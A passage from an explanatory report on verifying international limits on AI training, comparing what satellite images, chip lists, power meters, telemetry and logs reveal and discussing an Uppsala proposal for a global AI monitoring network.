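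Facility power is the only one of these records that says much about the kind of work. At a few readings a second it can show a training-like cycle but not the individual layers of a model. The meter could enforce that limit with a simple electrical filter between the circuit that measures power and the one that records it. A basic filter lets through a fraction

1/√(1 + (*f*/*f*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

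of a signal at frequency *f*, where *f*<sub>c</sub> is the filter's cutoff. With a cutoff of 10 Hz, over 99% of a one-second cycle remains, but only 5% of a signal at 200 Hz and 0.1% of one at 10,000 Hz. Both sides could inspect such a filter much more easily than they could inspect software. They would still have to check that nothing in the meter stored the faster signal.

Operators could also publish commitments to their logs and checkpoints, which give away almost nothing but support no analysis on their own.

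| Record | What an outsider could conclude alone | What else it reveals | Whom the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Where large sites are, their rough capacity, and whether they are running | Layout and progress of construction | The satellite's owner, unless several sources agree |
| Chip counts and locations | The most computation that listed chips could do | Purchases, growth and the whereabouts of valuable hardware | Whoever compiles the list and protects the chips' keys |
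| Facility power, 2 to 20 readings a second | Whether the load has a training-like cycle | Length of iterations, interruptions, busy periods | Whoever installs and guards the meter |
| Published commitments to logs | That nobody has changed the files since | Number of files and when the operator saved them | The operator, for everything in the files |
| Chip telemetry, once a second | Whether a chip is probably training | Utilization, faults, limits on model size, perhaps the type of model | The chip vendor and whoever controls the software |
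| Board-level power, tens of thousands of readings a second | Whether a chip is training, running inference or doing other work | Layers and dimensions of the model | Whoever installs the probes and supplies reference recordings |
| Full training logs | What the operator says it did, and whether the account is consistent | Settings, methods and data mixture | The operator, for the truth of every entry |
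| Checkpoints, with code and data | Whether declared training gives the declared result, and what the model can do | The model itself | The operator, for any runs it has not declared |

The first four records are much easier to share than the last four, but three of them show little or nothing about what the chips compute. An agreement that limited the number or size of datacenters could rely heavily on satellite images and chip lists. A ban on large training runs would also need the power record, and a rule about training data would need files that no rival is likely to receive.

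### The Uppsala proposal

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari set out a plan for a worldwide monitoring network. They based the plan on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. They found that states in two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other, while 47.4% of the mechanisms in treaties with more parties use inspectors from an institution. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

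The plan calls for a new organization that would work with industry as the chemical weapons inspectorate does, but gather data continuously, as the nuclear test-ban network does. Its Global AI Monitoring Network would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud APIs (which connect customers' programs to AI models) and voluntary telemetry. Inspectors would visit when the data looked unusual or a state asked, and would visit the most important sites routinely.

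Power-grid data could be shared raw if it came from dedicated meters with the limits described above. Ordinary utility records would be much less useful because their fifteen-minute averages smooth out the training cycle and they omit electricity that a site generates itself. Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that total energy could give a reasonable estimate of the operations performed, though perhaps only for large violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that the energy per operation varied more than twentyfold on a single chip, so even that looks optimistic unless the verifier already knows what kind of work the chips did.

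Of the other three, export records are the best candidate for sharing. Each shipment leaves one country and enters another, so two customs services can record it independently, and investigators could start with any mismatch. Governments would have to accept that the records also reveal suppliers and customers. Chips that stay in the country where they were made don't appear in the records, so the records would show more about a country that imports its chips than about one that makes them.

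Cloud providers could not share their raw usage logs, because the logs show who uses a service, when and how much, and may include the text of requests. A provider could publish hourly totals, but it would have to calculate them from logs that nobody else can see. The totals would also leave out any model that the developer uses only internally.

Voluntary telemetry would be easy to send, but each operator would choose which chips to report on and could stop at any time, so a gap in the data would prove nothing. The data would be less useful for catching violations than for building the public collection of reference recordings that analysts need.

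The plan also includes automatic triggers, so that an unusual reading leads to an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that this should happen because formal challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would address that political weakness, but they give a great deal of power to whoever writes the trigger and sets its threshold. With false-alarm rates like those in the single-chip tests, inspectors would have far more alarms than they could investigate. The arrangement would be much easier to trust if every member received the readings and the trigger's code and could run the test itself. The proposal calls for members to share information, but leaves trigger calibration and access rules to later work.

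### Can a limit set today last?

An AI developer could not take back records it had shared, and better analysis may later extract more from them than the developer expected. Russia and the United States both kept the missile telemetry they had shared under START after the treaty expired, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it stays useful for as long as the missiles remain in service.

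Capping how much data a sensor records limits how much any future method can extract from it. A meter that takes 20 two-byte readings a second records about 3.5 megabytes a day, or 1.3 gigabytes a year. A model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, about 1,600 times as much, so a year of facility power readings can't contain the weights. The readings could contain the number of layers or the batch size, which take only a few bytes to write down. The parties should run experiments to find out whether they do before agreeing on a sampling rate.

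Technology can also make a limit stricter than it needs to be. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellites now offer 25-centimetre images, sharper than the Open Skies Treaty allows. The treaty's members can revise its limits on sensor performance by consensus, without amending the treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, since hardware and training methods change much faster than aircraft cameras. But any change would apply only to new recordings, so tightening a limit could not remove detail from recordings that rivals already held.

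Combining records creates a further risk. For example, a rival can use the chip count from a chip list and a run's power trace to estimate the run's computation. The parties therefore have to test all the records together for leaks, along with satellite images and anything companies publish.

The same combination helps a verifier. Suppose a site declares 90,000 chips, which should draw 126 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, but its meter reads 140 megawatts. The extra 14 megawatts could power 10,000 undeclared chips. It might also mean that each declared chip and its share of the equipment used 1.56 kilowatts, so the comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the power used per chip.

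Because batteries can smooth out the training cycle, an agreement could require a meter on the chip side of every large energy store. These meters could use the same filter and sampling rate as a meter at the gate, so their full output would reveal little more. But they would have to sit farther inside the building, and the operator would have to let a rival's inspectors check that the plans showed every such store.

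The American complaint about targeting also applies to datacenters. The location of a very large site is rarely secret, since anyone can buy satellite images of it. A chip list would also reveal which sites mattered most, and a power trace would reveal when they were busy. A live trace would show an attacker within seconds whether a strike or a cyberattack had shut the site down.

Delaying the data by a day would prevent that last use with little harm to verification. A longer delay would protect commercial secrets better, because AI methods go out of date quickly, but it would also weaken the warning. With the 65 days that START allowed for missile tapes, a site with 100,000 chips could finish five runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, one after another, before a rival saw the first reading.
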